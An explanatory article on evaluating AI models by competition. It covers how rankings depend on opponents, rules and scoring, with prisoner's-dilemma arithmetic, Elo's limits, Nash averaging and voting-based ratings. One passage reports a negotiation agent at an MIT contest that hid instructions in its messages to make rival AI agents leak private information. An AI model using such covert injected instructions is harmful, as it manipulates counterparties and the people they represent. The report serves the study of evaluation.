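# Evaluating AI models by competition: how results depend on the opponents and the environment

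## What a competition between AI models measures

A competitive evaluation tests an AI model by placing it in a game, a market or a simulated society with other agents and recording how well it does. The other agents may be language models, simpler programs or people. Chess programs have competed in tournaments for decades. Language models now play board games against each other, haggle over second-hand goods and, in a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena, run rival vending machines. These evaluations usually produce a ranking, often based on Elo ratings. An Elo rating is a single number for each player, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

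Most tests of AI models are fixed, meaning that every model gets the same questions, such as a set of mathematics problems, and one model's answers don't affect what another faces. Once models answer nearly every question correctly, the score no longer separates them (saturation). The questions also leak into the text on which developers train new models, so a right answer may come from memory (contamination). *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) presents a competition designed to avoid both problems. Seven language models talk in private and vote each other out until two remain, and the eliminated models then choose the winner. A new model can always beat the current leader, and there is no answer key to memorise because the opponents adapt.

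A drawback of competition is that the difficulty of the task depends partly on the other entrants. A student's exam score doesn't depend on who else sat the exam, but a chess player who wins 80% of her games may simply have met weak players. Insa Cabrera (2016), in *Towards a Universal Test of Social Intelligence*, put several learning programs together into a test designed for one agent at a time. Difficulty then no longer closely followed the complexity of the environment, and even an extra agent that moved at random could badly lower the learners' scores.

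### Agents, opponents and environments

An agent is whatever receives observations and chooses actions in the competition. A language model agent consists of the model and its harness, which is the prompts, tools and memory through which the model takes part. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, ran nine models through four harnesses in ten board games and found that the same model could perform differently when the harness changed. A results table that lists only model names therefore doesn't fully identify the agents that competed.

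A strategy specifies what an agent does in each situation it can meet. Evaluators can read a short program's strategy from its code. Nobody can write down the full strategy of a language model, so evaluators have to infer it from how the model plays, and they see only the situations that the competition happened to produce.

The opponent population is the set of agents a model competes against and the share of each. The shares matter as well as the types of agent, because an auction with ten aggressive bidders and one cautious one is a different test from an auction with one aggressive bidder and ten cautious ones. In self-play, all the competitors are copies of one model, while in mixed play, different models share an environment. A round robin is a tournament in which every entrant plays every other entrant, and sometimes a copy of itself.

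The environment is everything in the competition except the agents: the payoffs, the length, what each agent can see, whether agents can talk, whether anything enforces their agreements, and how the organiser turns results into scores. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (2026), a paper on language-model agents that adapt as they compete, counts the other agents as part of each agent's environment, which makes sense from that agent's point of view. Separating the agents from the environment, as Insa Cabrera does, is better for evaluation because the evaluator can then change one while keeping the other fixed.

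Insa Cabrera's formal definition shows what the separation involves. Leaving out a further weight for the seat or role that the agent occupies, the score of an agent $\pi$ is

$$S(\pi)=\sum_{\mu} w(\mu)\sum_{l} w(l)\,R(\pi,\mu,l)$$

where $\mu$ runs over the environments, $l$ runs over the possible line-ups of other agents, and $R$ is the result that $\pi$ can expect in that environment with that line-up. The weights $w$ fix how much each environment and each line-up counts. Somebody has to choose them, and the mathematics offers no help with the choice. A contest that admits whoever signs up has weights as well. They are just the ones that the sign-up sheet produced.

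### The prisoner's dilemma and three simple strategies

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other side's loss, as in chess or in poker for money. General-sum games don't have that restriction, so the players can gain together or lose together. Trade and price-setting are general-sum, and so are most tasks that people might give an AI agent.

The best-known general-sum game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect (betray the other). The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the game famous with a computer tournament, and *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat* lists the payoffs he used. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

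In a single round, defecting scores more whatever the other player does. It earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 point when they could have had 3. The iterated prisoner's dilemma repeats the game, which changes the dilemma because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) explains, a player can use its current move to reward or punish what the other did earlier.

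Three strategies are enough to see what follows. Always-cooperate and always-defect do what their names suggest. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Over 200 rounds, the length of Axelrod's games, each strategy in the left-hand column earns these totals:

| Strategy | Against always-cooperate | Against always-defect | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
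| Always-cooperate | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Always-defect | 1,000 | 200 | 204 |
| Tit-for-tat | 600 | 199 | 600 |

A table like this, which shows what each strategy earns against each of the others, is called a payoff matrix. Always-defect scores 204 against tit-for-tat's 199 because it earns 5 points in the first round while tit-for-tat earns 0. Both then defect for the remaining 199 rounds and earn 1 point in each.

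In a round robin with one entry of each strategy, where every program also plays a copy of itself, always-defect wins with 1,404 points, followed by tit-for-tat with 1,399 and always-cooperate with 1,200. If a second tit-for-tat enters, each tit-for-tat scores 1,999, always-cooperate 1,800 and always-defect 1,608. Always-defect drops from first place to last, although the rules and the original three programs are unchanged.

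### How the rules favour one behaviour over another

Changes to the environment can alter the entrants' ranking just as much. For example, if the payoff for mutual cooperation were 6 points instead of 3, a player would score one point less by defecting against a cooperator than by cooperating, and two players who trusted each other would have no reason to defect.

The length of a match affects cooperation because players can retaliate only if there are later rounds. In a single round, there is no threat of retaliation. In a long match with a known end, a player can safely defect in the last round. If both players expect this, they also gain nothing by cooperating in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. When neither player knows which round is the last, they can't reason backwards from it, and a reputation for cooperating can be worth keeping.

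Bluffing works only when information is hidden. A poker player gains nothing by betting heavily on a weak hand if the cards lie face up. Communication favours agents that are good at making deals. Two shops that can message each other may agree to keep prices high, whereas two shops that see only each other's prices have to guess, and one may well undercut the other. Communication also favours agents that are good at manipulation. According to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, one of the most effective agents in a negotiation contest at MIT hid instructions in its messages that got its opponents to reveal private information. This tactic works only if the agents can exchange text and the opponent follows instructions contained in it. A human negotiator would probably have ignored them.

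How well an honest agent does in a trading competition depends on whether promises are enforced. If a referee penalizes agents for breaking promises, an honest trader does well. Without penalties, an agent that takes the money and delivers nothing does better, at least until the others stop trading with it.

The result also depends on the scoring rule, which is the easiest part to overlook. If the two round robins above had been scored by matches won instead of total points, always-defect would have come first in both, because it beats always-cooperate by 1,000 to 0 and tit-for-tat by 204 to 199. Tit-for-tat does very well on total points in the larger field, but it can never win a match, because each of its defections copies an earlier one by its opponent. When the rules reward only first place, as in Agent Island, a gamble that usually ends in last place can be better than a safe second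 place.

### Capability, disposition and success

A model's place on a leaderboard depends on its capability, disposition and success. Capability is what the model can do when it tries, such as working out the best reply or remembering an offer from forty messages ago. Disposition is what it tends to do when it has several options, such as whether it lies when nobody would find out. Success is how well the resulting behaviour does in a particular environment against a particular population of opponents.

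Suppose two language models analyze the prisoner's dilemma equally well, and both infer that betrayal in the last round carries no penalty. If only one of them betrays, it scores 2 points more, and a reader of the ranking may think it is the smarter model. In a contest where agents choose their partners by reputation, the same two models might finish in the opposite order. The models are equally capable but differ in disposition, and which disposition scores higher depends on the contest.

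Insa Cabrera avoids part of this problem by defining a socially intelligent agent as one that performs well among other agents. The definition leaves out traits such as generosity unless they raise the agent's reward. It is consistent, but it doesn't help determine whether the top scorer succeeded by cheating.

Murphy's scoring of Agent Island assumes that a model's skill is the same whoever its opponents are. Each model gets one skill number, and its estimated chance of winning a game is that number divided by the sum of all the players' numbers. Yet models from a finalist's own developer were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for it than models from other developers were, and Murphy accepts that this calls the scoring into question. Some of a model's apparent skill may reflect how many jurors come from its own developer. *MINDGAMES* (2026), which describes a live arena of text-based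 games for language models, concludes more broadly that leaderboards of this kind do not measure one stable quality across environments.

Experiments can separate the effects of capability and disposition by varying each independently. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold real belongings on behalf of the company's staff. A stronger model got better prices. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect once Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices of the people who gave those instructions. Clubic reports a similar pattern from a later experiment in which staff swapped books. Ruthless agents scored 0.02 points more than cooperative ones, and agents on the stronger model scored 0.12 points more than agents on the weaker one.

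So capability mattered more than tone in these two markets, but it is unclear whether this would hold in others. The traders were colleagues using models from a single developer, and Anthropic notes that it did not make the first market especially competitive. An instruction in a prompt may also be a poor proxy for a trained disposition.

### Why developers and buyers care

These distinctions matter more in practice as AI models increasingly deal with one another. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a new economic layer in which AI agents transact and coordinate at a scale and speed beyond direct human oversight. For someone buying an agent to negotiate or set prices, its score against one set of agents may be a poor guide to how it will do against the agents it will meet. In Project Deal, sales by the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged $24.18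 when the buyer's agent was the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and $18.63 when it was another Opus. The averages cover different goods, so part of the gap may come from what was on sale. The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. Ratings of how fair the deals were were almost identical for the two models, which suggests that customer satisfaction can't replace testing.

Developers also need to know whether a new version of an agent is better than the last. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* points out that an agent's gain may come from the revision, from the opponent population or from chance. A revision that does well against the latest opponents may only be exploiting them, and may do badly against strategies the agent met earlier. Developers also have to decide how their agents should behave. Clubic, citing the Financial Times,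 reports that Anthropic is preparing negotiation norms for its agents, which will increasingly face competitors' agents. A developer who picks the disposition that tops a leaderboard gets one suited to the entrants on that leaderboard.

### What each kind of evidence can isolate

When the payoffs are known, mathematics can show how a ranking must change with the entrants, but not how any actual model will play. Tournaments between fixed programs come closest to isolating success, because the strategies are written in the code and don't change between matches. Controlled experiments change only one rule or one set of opponents, so researchers can attribute a difference in behaviour or score to that change. Tests of trained game agents with unfamiliar partners and rivals show whether skill learned in one population still works in another.

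Public contests and leaderboards cover many more models, but the entrants, the harnesses and sometimes the rules change together, which makes causes hard to identify. Long simulations of markets and societies include effects that take time to build up, such as debt or a bad reputation, but they usually provide few runs to compare. Records from systems in real use involve the opponents and stakes that buyers care about, but they seldom include a second version of the same market with only the model changed.

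## Mathematical results: how a score depends on the entrants

Anyone who knows what every strategy earns against every other can skip the competition and work out the scores by arithmetic. Suppose that the entrants meet in pairs in one environment. Write $x_j$ for the share of strategy $j$ in the opponent population and $a_{ij}$ for what strategy $i$ earns against it. The average score of strategy $i$ is then

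$$f_i=\sum_j x_j\,a_{ij}$$

This is Insa Cabrera's formula restricted to a single environment and one opponent at a time. The rules of the game determine the payoffs, and the list of entrants determines the shares. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the arithmetic is simple enough to show exactly when changing the payoffs or the shares reorders the ranking.

### How common tit-for-tat has to be

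Axelrod's matches lasted 200 rounds. Theorists usually prefer matches of uncertain length, in which each round leads to another with a fixed probability $w$. A match then lasts $1/(1-w)$ rounds on average, or ten rounds when $w=0.9$. In the usual notation, the payoffs are still $T=5$ for defecting against a cooperator, $R=3$ for mutual cooperation, $P=1$ for mutual defection and $S=0$ for cooperating with a defector.

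Two copies of tit-for-tat cooperate in every round, so each can expect $R/(1-w)$ points, or 30 at $w=0.9$. Against always-defect, tit-for-tat gets $S$ in the opening round and $P$ in every later one, which comes to $S+wP/(1-w)=9$. Always-defect gets $T$ in the opening round and $P$ after that, for a total of 14. The same reasoning fills in the rest of the payoff matrix at $w=0.9$:

| Strategy | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defect | Against always-cooperate |
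|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |
| Always-defect | 14 | 10 | 50 |
| Always-cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 |

In a population that contains only tit-for-tat, with share $p$, and always-defect, tit-for-tat scores $30p+9(1-p)$ and always-defect scores $14p+10(1-p)$. Tit-for-tat is ahead when $17p>1$, so it needs to make up more than 1/17 of the population, or about 6%. The threshold is this low because tit-for-tat earns 16 points more than always-defect does against tit-for-tat, and only one point less against always-defect.

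Shorter matches shrink that advantage. At $w=0.75$, the 16 points become 4 and the threshold rises to 1/5. At $w=0.25$, always-defect earns 5.33 against tit-for-tat, while tit-for-tat earns only 4 against itself, so always-defect scores higher in every mixture of the two and there is no threshold at all. (Tournaments between language models have since used the same termination probabilities of 10%, 25% and 75%.)

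The boundary between these cases is the value of $w$ at which a lone defector in a population of tit-for-tat does no better than its neighbours:

$$\frac{R}{1-w}\;\ge\;T+\frac{wP}{1-w}$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-w$ and collecting the terms in $w$ gives

$$w\;\ge\;\frac{T-R}{T-P}=\frac{5-3}{5-1}=\frac12$$

Above one half, the threshold share for these payoffs is $(1-w)/(3w-1)$. It falls from the whole population at $w=1/2$ to 1/197 at $w=0.99$.

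The condition covers only always-defect. A program that alternates between defecting and cooperating gets 5 points from tit-for-tat in one round and 0 in the next, for a total of $5/(1-w^2)$. Tit-for-tat scores at least as much against itself only if $w$ is at least 2/3. At $w=0.6$, tit-for-tat earns 7.5 points against itself, while always-defect earns 6.5 against it and the alternator earns 7.8. A population of tit-for-tat would therefore hold off always-defect but lose ground to the alternator, so whether tit-for-tat counts as stable depends on which rivals the analyst considers.

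### Same rules, different entrants

Hold $w$ at 0.9 and change only the opponent population. Let 20% of the entrants play tit-for-tat, 20% always-defect and 60% always-cooperate. From the matrix above,

$$f_{\text{tit-for-tat}}=0.2\times30+0.2\times9+0.6\times30=25.8$$

$$f_{\text{always-defect}}=0.2\times14+0.2\times10+0.6\times50=34.8$$

Always-defect wins comfortably. If the always-cooperators are replaced with more copies of tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat still scores 25.8, because it earns 30 against either an always-cooperator or another tit-for-tat. Always-defect falls to 13.2. Tit-for-tat now wins only because always-defect earns less from the rest of the field.

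In many settings the field then responds to the scores. Developers copy designs that work and drop designs that don't. The standard model of this process is the replicator equation, which García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, give as

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=x_i\,(f_i-\bar f)$$

where $\bar f$ is the average score in the population. A strategy that scores above the average gains share and one that scores below it loses share.

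When the equation starts from the population with 60% always-cooperate, always-defect at first grows to roughly three-quarters of the population. By then few always-cooperators remain for it to exploit. Tit-for-tat's share never drops below about 17%, nearly three times the 6% it needs, and it then takes over almost completely. An evaluator who picked the top-ranked strategy at the start would have chosen always-defect, which later dies out.

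### Evolutionary stability

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy about fifty years ago. When nearly everyone uses such a strategy, any small group of newcomers using a different one does worse than the incumbents. In the notation above, strategy $i$ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy $j$, either $a_{ii}>a_{ji}$, or $a_{ii}=a_{ji}$ and $a_{ij}>a_{jj}$. The second case covers newcomers that do as well against incumbents as the incumbents themselves do, but worse than the incumbents against other newcomers.

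Tit-for-tat passes the test against always-defect at $w=0.9$, since it earns 30 points against itself and always-defect earns only 14 against it. It fails against always-cooperate because all four payoffs between the two strategies are 30. Selection therefore neither removes nor favours always-cooperators, and their share can drift upwards by chance. When they pass 4/9 of the population, a lone defector earns more than 30 points and can spread. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this an indirect invasion because always-defect can't displace tit-for-tat until always-cooperators have become common enough.

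With enough repetition and no limit on the strategies allowed, no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, including tit-for-tat, is evolutionarily stable. García and van Veelen add that a population can leave any equilibrium by an indirect route. In theory, populations should therefore cycle between cooperation and defection, and they do in García and van Veelen's simulations. Cleverer strategies don't remove the cycles. García and van Veelen argue that the amount of cooperation depends more on how new strategies arise than on how clever they are.

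The theorem covers an unlimited set of strategies. Real contests have a short list of entrants, and the make-up of that list also affects the result. García and Traulsen point out that a model with only tit-for-tat, always-cooperate and always-defect is biased towards cooperation, because two of its three strategies are cooperative. There are eight deterministic strategies that use only the opponent's last move (one choice for the first round and one reply to each possible move). Their simulations gave somewhat less cooperation with all eight than with the original three. One of the added strategies, which cooperates once and then always defects, could become about as common as always-defect, though few modellers would think to include it. García and Traulsen describe tit-for-tat's success in Axelrod's tournament as "highly environment dependent", since it never wins a match.

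### What an Elo rating can represent

Elo, the rating behind many leaderboards, predicts that player $i$ beats player $j$ with probability

$$\hat p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the two ratings. A lead of 200 points means an expected win rate of 76%. After each game, the system moves the ratings in proportion to the surprise. With the common step size of 32, a player who leads by 200 points gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat.

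*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that these ratings stop changing, on average, when each player's predicted win rate against the whole field equals its actual one. The ratings therefore fit each player's overall win rate, so two tournaments with quite different results between individual players can produce identical ratings if each player's overall win rate is the same in both.

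To see what gets lost, convert each win probability into log-odds, $A_{ij}=\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}$. An even match has log-odds of 0, a 75% favourite has 1.1 and a 99% favourite has 4.6. Balduzzi and colleagues show that any table of log-odds splits into two parts:

$$A_{ij}=(r_i-r_j)+C_{ij}$$

Here $r_i$ is player $i$'s average log-odds against the field. The difference $r_i-r_j$ is the transitive part, which a single number per player can express. The remainder $C_{ij}$ is the cyclic part, which depends on the particular pairing. Elo can predict every pairing correctly only if the cyclic part is zero, and this happens exactly when the log-odds around every loop of three players cancel out:

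$$A_{ij}+A_{jk}+A_{ki}=0$$

If Ann beats Bob twice for every loss and Bob beats Cat three times for every loss, Elo ratings can fit all three pairings only if Ann beats Cat exactly six times for every loss. This condition is much stronger than requiring that the players can be put in order. If Ann beat Cat only three times for every loss, the order would still be Ann, Bob, Cat, but no set of Elo ratings would fit.

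Elo fails most seriously when dominance is cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. All three get the same rating, so Elo predicts a 50% chance of winning for each player in every pairing, even if each result is certain.

Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle of this kind in published results for seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a separate Go program called Zen. The cycle consisted of Zen and two AlphaGo versions, one using a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other using a policy network, which proposes moves. The table gives the chance that the program named first wins. The last column is for a variant of Elo that Balduzzi and colleagues devised.

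| Pairing | Actual results | Elo | Elo with two extra numbers per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network against policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy network against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. In the third, it correctly favours the policy network over Zen but badly understates the network's advantage. The variant gives each player a pair of numbers $(c_1,c_2)$ in addition to its rating, and adds the term $c_{i1}c_{j2}-c_{i2}c_{j1}$ to the predicted log-odds. That term can favour A over B, B over C and C over A at the same time, so the variant predicts all three favourites correctly. However, it no longer yields a single ranking, which is what most leaderboard readers want.

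### Duplicate entrants

Even a rating that handles cycles can depend on how many copies of each player take part. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99% of the time, so every log-odds is 4.6 or −4.6. Averaged over the field, all three players score 0. If a second copy of C enters, the averages become −1.15 for A, 1.15 for B and 0 for each copy of C. B now looks like the best player only because C, which it beats, has entered twice.

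The same thing happens without a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three players in a clear order. A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. When the field contains ten copies of B, the Elo ratings imply that A has only a 63% chance of beating C. Most of the games now involve B, and A and C get fairly similar results against B, so their ratings end up close together.

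A developer that enters five slightly different versions of one model does much the same thing, perhaps unintentionally. An organiser could remove near-duplicates by hand, but would first have to decide how similar two models must be to count as duplicates.

Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed as an automatic remedy, replaces the actual shares of the entrants with shares calculated from the results. The name refers to Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. The method has four steps:

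1. Put the log-odds for every pairing into a table.
2. Treat the table as a game between two people, each of whom picks an entrant. Each person's payoff is the log-odds that their entrant beats the other's. Either may pick by lottery, for example A half the time and B half the time.
3. Find the equilibrium of this game, which is a lottery that no choice of entrant beats on average. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
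4. Rate each entrant by its average log-odds against opponents drawn from that lottery.

In the example with three players, the equilibrium picks each player a third of the time and every rating is 0. When the second C enters, A and B keep a third each, the two copies of C get a sixth each, and every rating is still 0. If one entrant has better than even odds against all the others, the equilibrium always picks it, and every other entrant's rating becomes its record against that one. Adding more players that the top entrant beats then doesn't change the existing ratings.

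### Objections to Nash averaging

The equilibrium can jump after a tiny change in the results, as in another example from Balduzzi and colleagues. Suppose that A beats B and B beats C, each with log-odds of about 1.5 (a win rate of 82%), and that C is very slightly favored against A. The three form a cycle and all get a rating of 0. If the results between A and C shift just enough to favor A, then A beats both of the others, the lottery puts all its weight on A, and B's rating drops to about −1.5, although none of B's own results has noticeably changed. A few hundred games per pairing would not be enough to tell whether A or C is favored.

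Lanctot and colleagues object that the ratings can depend on very little of the data. Nash averaging also works when agents perform tasks instead of playing each other. One side of the imaginary game then picks an agent, and the other side picks the tasks on which the agent will do worst. Balduzzi and colleagues had applied it to 20 agents and 54 Atari video games and found that the human baseline tied with the best programs. They concluded that the superhuman results on this benchmark arose because it contained too many games that suit programs. Lanctot and colleagues repeated the exercise with eight agents. The equilibrium gave weight to only four of the 54 games and produced a four-way tie. After they added human scores and an agent that moved at random, the equilibrium again used four games, but only one of them (Breakout) was the same. The ratings were therefore sensitive to new entrants,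 even though Nash averaging protects them against duplicates.

The results on AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language-model agents, are harder to accept. GPT-4 came first on every task except web shopping. The equilibrium put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping and the rest on a household task. With these weights, GPT-4 tied for first with the older GPT-3.5-turbo. This is arguably the right result for a user who wants to know how a model performs in the worst case, but most people look up rankings for other reasons.

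Ignoring duplicates is also a problem in principle. Lanctot and colleagues note that if copies of a task make no difference, an evaluator has no way to mark a task as important. The same goes for opponents. If nine out of ten agents in a market run on the same model, a buyer would want the rating to reflect that, which is the case for weighting opponents by expected use. Balduzzi and colleagues concede that their method takes control away from the user, who may have good reason to prefer different weights. They also warn that it can be no better than the pool of agents and tasks it starts from.

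I think the disagreement is partly about what counts as a bias.

Extra copies of an entrant distort a measure of skill, but a forecast of how an agent will do in a field that really contains those copies should include them.

### Ratings borrowed from elections

Lanctot and colleagues propose treating evaluation as an election. Each task or match is a voter that ranks the agents, and a voting rule combines the rankings, so nobody has to decide how many points in one game equal a point in another. Nash averaging needs such a conversion. On the raw Atari scores, it would have put all its weight on a skiing game only because scores in that game are large negative numbers.

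A voting rule also makes the evaluator's priorities explicit. In one example, a pentathlon, agent C finishes ahead of A in most events and ahead of B in most events, yet Elo gives A and C the same rating. An agent that wins every head-to-head comparison in this way is a Condorcet winner, and some rules, such as ranked pairs and Copeland's method (which counts the rivals an agent beats head to head), always put it first. Other rules award points for each place and add them up. Under these rules, if two separate sets of tasks each produce the same winner, so does the combined set. No rule that always returns a definite winner can guarantee both properties.

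Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries, a voting rule that may return a lottery over agents and that ignores cloned agents. The calculation closely resembles Nash averaging, except that the imaginary game is between agents only and its payoffs are margins of votes. An opponent in this game therefore can't drop a task, but the evaluator can still give important tasks more votes.

They tested several voting rules on records of 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances and betrayals. In each of 50 trials, they ranked the players on 28,049 games and counted how many pairs of players finished in the opposite order in the other 3,000. Copeland's method made the fewest errors, significantly fewer than Elo, whereas Borda, a rule that awards points for places, did worse than Elo. So whether a social choice method predicts better than Elo depends on the voting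 rule.

Rankings discard margins, so an agent gets the same credit for winning a task narrowly as for winning it by a lot. As a compromise, *Nash without Numbers* (2026) gives each agent one of four grades on a task, according to the quarter of the field it finished in, and computes an equilibrium from the grades. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) instead lets the equilibrium vary with the context. It tests the idea on language models and on driving agents across 256 configurations. Its ratings beat the alternatives in head-to-head comparisons on both benchmarks, though that criterion is close to what an equilibrium method is designed to optimise.

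### Games with many players and shared interests

Nash averaging assumes two sides with opposed interests. In such games, all equilibria have the same value, so it matters little which one the evaluator finds. In general-sum games, the choice of equilibrium can matter. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, and a driver's rating would depend entirely on which one the evaluator chose.

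Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, get around this with a looser kind of equilibrium. Imagine a coordinator who draws a combined plan for all the players from some distribution $\sigma$. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would gain by ignoring the coordinator and committing to one strategy in advance. The rating of a strategy is what a player would gain, on average, by committing to it:

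$$r_p(a'_p)=\sum_a \sigma(a)\,\bigl[G_p(a'_p,a_{-p})-G_p(a)\bigr]$$

Here $G_p$ is player $p$'s payoff, $a$ is the combined plan, and $a_{-p}$ is the other players' part of it. In equilibrium the gain is never positive, so the best possible rating is 0.

The algorithm chooses among equilibria by looking for the distribution that makes the largest gain as small as possible. It fixes the ratings of the strategies with that gain, then repeats the search for the remaining strategies until all have a rating. Several distributions may fit, but they all give the same ratings. Marris and colleagues prove that adding copies of a strategy does not change the ratings, and describe theirs as the first rating with that property for general-sum games with any number of players.

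They illustrate it with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose 8 points if they choose the same move. Rock takes 4 points from scissors, paper takes 2 from rock and scissors takes 1 from paper. If all three moves are equally common, the score formula gives −2 for rock, −2.33 for paper and −3.67 for scissors. If 80% of opponents play paper and the others split evenly between rock and scissors, scissors moves from last place to first with −0.4, ahead of rock with −2 and paper with −6.3. If all opponents played rock, paper would rank first. The three moves have equal deviation ratings in all of these populations.

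On LiveBench, a benchmark of 18 tasks for language models, the method produced a four-way tie between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, each of which was strong on different tasks. Plain averages and Elo produced almost the same ratings as each other, and neither showed this grouping. The tie is informative for someone studying the models' strengths, but less useful to a company that has to pick one model and knows it mostly needs summaries.

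*Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) addresses leaderboards where users submit prompts and a judge compares two models' answers. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that Elo doesn't use task information, so on a leaderboard of this kind the ratings depend on the mix of prompts users send. Liu and colleagues argue that voting rules don't fully solve this problem, because they protect against cloned candidates but not against cloned votes, and on these leaderboards the prompts are the votes.

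Liu and colleagues instead propose a game with three players. The first picks a prompt and earns more the further apart it drives the two models' answers. The second, called the king, picks a model and tries to win the comparison. The third, called the rebel, picks a model to beat the king's and receives a penalty for choosing the same one. A model's rating is the king's expected payoff from choosing it at equilibrium. To keep duplicate prompts from influencing which equilibrium the method selects, they measure how similar two choices are by their payoffs and spread the weight across distinct choices. The usual measure of how evenly weight is spread counts every copy separately, and it did not give stable ratings.

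Liu and colleagues tried the method on 17 models and 500 prompts, then added copies of prompts on which the top model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. Its Elo rank fell sharply with 250 extra prompts, but it still ranked first under the new method with 500. The protection worked as designed in this test, but the result doesn't establish that Gemini was the best model, because it was also the judge. Liu and colleagues warn that it may have favoured its own answers. The method also needs a comparison of every pair of models on every prompt, which takes much more computation as models and prompts are added.

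Liu and colleagues also simulated developers trying to maximise their models' ratings. Those who maximised Elo kept improving the skill that was already over-represented in the prompts and neglected the others. Those who maximised the equilibrium rating spread their improvements across skills. Real developers also have other goals, so the simulation isolates the incentive a rating creates and doesn't forecast how they will behave.

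### How large the effect is for actual models

These results prove that a ranking can depend on the entrants and give the conditions under which it does. They do not establish how large the effect is for the models that people use. Whether the conditions hold is an empirical question, and the evidence so far is mixed.

In *Game Arena* (2026), the pairwise results among eight language models contained no cycles, and Elo, Copeland's method and ranked pairs put the models in the same order. This is good evidence that the order of these eight was robust to the choice of rating method. The predicted win rates could still be wrong, since players in a consistent order can violate Elo's condition, and adding a ninth model could create a cycle.

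*CHSM8* (2026), a paper on chess models that follow instructions about playing style, first rated each model by its score against a single opponent, a weakened version of the engine Stockfish. It then fitted ratings to all 64,746 games in the study. The ratings of the paper's own models rose by about 115 points, enough to turn an even match into an expected score of 66%, while the ratings of models that had done well against the weakened engine fell. The new ratings still didn't fit all the results. The paper attributes part of this misfit to intransitivity (A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, but C tends to beat A), which a single rating per model can't represent. The full set of games was also uneven, because the other developers' models never played each other.

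Elo can forecast well even when its model fits the data poorly. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that results from real games violate the model behind Elo, but that Elo and its close relatives still predicted the next result better than more complex systems on several datasets, including chess, Go, tennis and StarCraft. The more complex systems may often predict worse because they have more numbers to estimate from the same games. Elo may therefore be good enough for forecasting the next match within an established field, but it can mislead about a particular pairing, as the Go programs above show.

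Estimating the effect for language models requires their payoff matrix, which can only be obtained by playing matches. Twenty models make 190 pairings, and each pairing needs enough games to separate skill from luck. Changing the harness or the rules can alter any entry in the matrix, and adding a model adds a row and a column that the old results don't determine.

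## Tournaments between fixed programs

A payoff matrix is much easier to obtain when the entrants are computer programs whose code never changes. A match takes a fraction of a second, and the same two programs can play again under different rules. Around 1980, Axelrod ran two such tournaments for the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat won both, and Axelrod used its success as the basis for general advice about how to cooperate. Other researchers have since rerun the tournaments, scored them differently and added hundreds of entrants, so the evidence on how far the result holds for other sets of entrants is unusually good.

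### Axelrod's first tournament

In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) describes inviting game theorists from five disciplines to submit programs. He received fourteen and added one that chose its moves at random. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself, and Axelrod ranked them by total points. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest program and came first with an average of 504 points per match. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would each score 600.

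Axelrod calls a program nice if it is never the first to defect, or at least not before the last few rounds. The eight nice programs took the first eight places, with averages between 472 and 504, while the best of the others averaged 401. The nice programs did well partly because there were so many of them. Each earned about 600 points against every other nice program and against its own copy, and those eight matches were more than half of its 15 matches.

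Since the nice programs hardly differed in their scores against one another, their order depended on the other entrants, especially two that Axelrod calls kingmakers. The more important was Downing, named after its author. It estimated how its opponent reacted to cooperation and defection, and chose whatever seemed likely to score the most points. It began by assuming that opponents don't react at all, so it defected in the first two rounds. Tit-for-tat and the runner-up, by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, responded in a way that led Downing to cooperate, and they scored about 600 points against it. The other six nice programs scored between 158 and 309 against it.

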